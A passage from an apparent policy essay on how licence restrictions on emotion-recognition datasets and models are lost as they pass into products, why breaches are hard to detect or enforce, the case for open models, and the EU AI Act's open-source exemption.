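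Even if training required permission, the dataset's licence terms might not apply to the finished model, which can retain very little of the original data. For example, to score images, Radwan took about 50 pictures for each of nine emotion categories from EmoSet, a collection for research use only. An existing image model turned each picture into 768 numbers. Radwan averaged these within each category and calculated the direction along which the nine averages differed most, which is a single list of 768 numbers. It would be hard to argue that this list contains a copy of any photograph, although it would not exist without the collection. That argument would be easier to make about a large model that can reproduce passages from its training data.

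A contract can restrict more than copyright can. A data access agreement can require researchers not to publish a model trained on the data, or to publish it only with the same restrictions. The agreement binds those who sign it, but generally not a stranger who later downloads the model in good faith.

### How restrictions disappear along the way

The dataset called "emotion" on Hugging Face illustrates the whole path from corpus to product.

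1. **Corpus.** Researchers collected English tweets and used hashtags to label them with six emotions. Twitter's rules for developers prohibit using its data for surveillance.
2. **Dataset.** The Hugging Face page states that people should use the data only for education and research. It does not repeat Twitter's rule.
3. **Model.** A developer trained a small classifier, distilbert-base-uncased-emotion, on the data and published it under Apache 2.0, which allows any use.
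4. **Product.** A software company could now put the classifier into a "team mood" dashboard and sell it to employers. A lawyer who checked the components would find Apache 2.0 and approve it.

The fourth step is hypothetical, but the licence permits it. By then the ban on surveillance is gone, and it is not clear that anyone broke the law at any step. The note about education and research is a sentence on a web page, and the developer may not have needed permission to train the classifier.

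Licence terms are often lost or misreported when datasets and models are shared and reused. Longpre and colleagues (2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets for the Data Provenance Initiative and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence over 70% of the time and had errors in over half of cases. Jewitt and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets and models on Hugging Face into software on GitHub. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, developers had dropped restrictive clauses by relicensing under permissive terms.

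Sun and colleagues tested EmoLLaMA-chat-13B, a model specialised for emotion tasks, and list it under the MIT licence, although its developers built it on Meta's Llama 2. The Llama 2 licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include the original agreement. Meta's use policy also forbids inferring sensitive personal information without the rights and consents that the law requires. Those terms may still apply to EmoLLaMA, but a user who looked only at the MIT label would not know about them.

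A model can also have restrictions that the model it was built on lacks. PsyLLM, a counselling model in the same test, is for research and education only, but it is built on a Qwen model released under Apache 2.0. An employer that cannot use PsyLLM can use the Qwen model instead.

### Who could notice a breach, and who could sue

A company that scores messages on its own computers leaves almost no evidence that outsiders can see. Apache 2.0 requires people to keep copyright notices when they distribute software, but a company that only uses the software internally does not distribute it. Employees see, at most, the decision that follows. A breach would most likely surface through a whistleblower, a leaked contract, or documents disclosed in an unrelated lawsuit. Breaches by vendors and companion apps are easier to detect, because outsiders can buy or test their products. Even then, it would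 be difficult to prove that a particular set of 1,000 stories had helped to train a model.

A copyright owner who learned of a breach could sue. In 2008 a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, so such licences are enforceable in principle. But the owner of an emotion dataset is typically a university or a few researchers, who would have to pay lawyers to pursue a company over data they released for free. An employee whom emotion-recognition software had labelled resentful would usually have no claim under the licence, because the employee is not a party to it. Under version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, a breach ends the user's rights automatically, but the rights return if the user stops the breach within 30 days of discovering it. The owner can still seek compensation for the earlier use.

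Suppose an employer thinks that ignoring a dataset's licence carries a 2% chance of discovery, and that discovery would cost £20,000. The expected cost of the breach is £400, whereas collecting a similar dataset would cost about £9,000, which is what Sun and colleagues spent on CAREBench. An unscrupulous employer would breach the licence, though one with scruples and a large budget could pay for new data.

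Most employers would need neither. Qwen 3.5-9B, a general-purpose model under Apache 2.0, scored 0.617 on negative emotions in CAREBench, close to Claude and better than PsyLLM (0.593), EmoLLaMA (0.532) and the human strangers. An employer could learn this from the published paper without opening the dataset.

Radwan's method can score sentiment using very little emotion data. It uses about 50 short texts for each of nine emotion categories, and a language model helped draft about 60% of the texts. A program runs them through an open model and finds a direction in the model's internal activity, as it did for the pictures. A new text's sentiment score is its position along that direction. With Llama 3, the score ranked a randomly chosen positive film-review sentence above a negative one 77% of the time, compared with 83% for a classifier trained on 6,920 labelled sentences and 50% for guessing.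 Processing the texts took about two minutes on one graphics card.

The method was not entirely free of labels, because Radwan used labelled reviews to choose which layer of the model to read. With only 20 texts per category the figure fell to 69%, and with the emotion words alone it fell to chance. The score runs from negative to positive, so it cannot distinguish resentment from sadness. But that might be enough for an employer looking for unhappy teams, and no dataset licence could prevent this use.

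Restrictions make more difference when the data is hard to replace, such as real work messages linked to later resignations. A data enclave or no release is the sensible choice for such data, because a licence takes effect only after copies have been distributed.

### The case for openness

The strongest reason to publish models is that outsiders can check them. Dorn and colleagues could measure how often SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in African American Vernacular English because they could run the classifier on tweets they had chosen. A worker who wanted to challenge a score would have much more evidence if independent researchers had tested the same model.

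Some experiments require a model's weights, so they cannot be run on a model that people can reach only through a company's website. Radwan removed the sentiment direction from three models' internal activity and tested how well a small classifier could still detect sentiment in it. Accuracy fell by between 5.5 and 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions reduced it by less than one point. In the most affected model, accuracy dropped to about 50%, no better than guessing. A developer might be able to use the same operation defensively, to build a chatbot that responds less to its users' moods, though Radwan did not test conversations.

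Open models also make research cheaper. Sun and colleagues paid about $700 to run GPT-5.2 and Claude on their main tests, then ran more detailed experiments on only the four open models because including the other two would have been too expensive. Jin and colleagues trained their system in two to three hours on a single consumer graphics card, and they could compare it fairly with seven alternatives because they rebuilt all of them on the same open model. A university group, a trade union or a newspaper could afford work on this scale. So could a small company with bad intentions, but large employers can pay for closed models anyway. Closing everything would therefore hinder independent auditors more than it would hinder the best-funded misusers.

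Licence restrictions can also block improvements that a dataset's creators would welcome. Everyone who contributed to CAREBench lives in the UK or the US and speaks English as a first language, and Sun and colleagues note that their findings may not hold in other cultures. A group in Nairobi could translate the stories into Swahili and collect new labels, but it could not share the translation without permission. Sun and colleagues would probably grant it, but having to ask would delay the group, and the clause does little to stop an employer that works in secret.

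Researchers can release some parts of their work and withhold others. Dindar and colleagues released the model but withheld the recordings, and other researchers could publish code and test results while keeping personal data in an enclave. The argument for auditing supports access to models and the means of testing them, but it is a much weaker reason to make identifiable people's private messages public.

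### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption does not cover systems placed on the market or put into service as high-risk systems, or systems that fall under Article 5 (prohibited practices) or Article 50 (transparency).

An employer that used a free program, published under Apache 2.0, to rate people's moods from webcam images in staff meetings would break the workplace ban in Article 5(1)(f), just as if it had bought the program. A vendor that packaged the program for that purpose could not rely on the exemption either. A companion app that used Dindar and colleagues' assistant to infer emotions from users' voices would have to tell them so under Article 50(3). A text classifier intended for evaluating employees would still count as high-risk even if it were free.

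The EU AI Act's open-source exemption mostly covers harmless systems, such as a free and private writing assistant. Developers who restrict use may not qualify for it. According to the Act's recitals, free and open-source licences let people run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve the software. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, licences limited to research or non-commercial use do not qualify. A developer who adds such a limit to discourage misuse could therefore take on more legal duties than one who allows any use.
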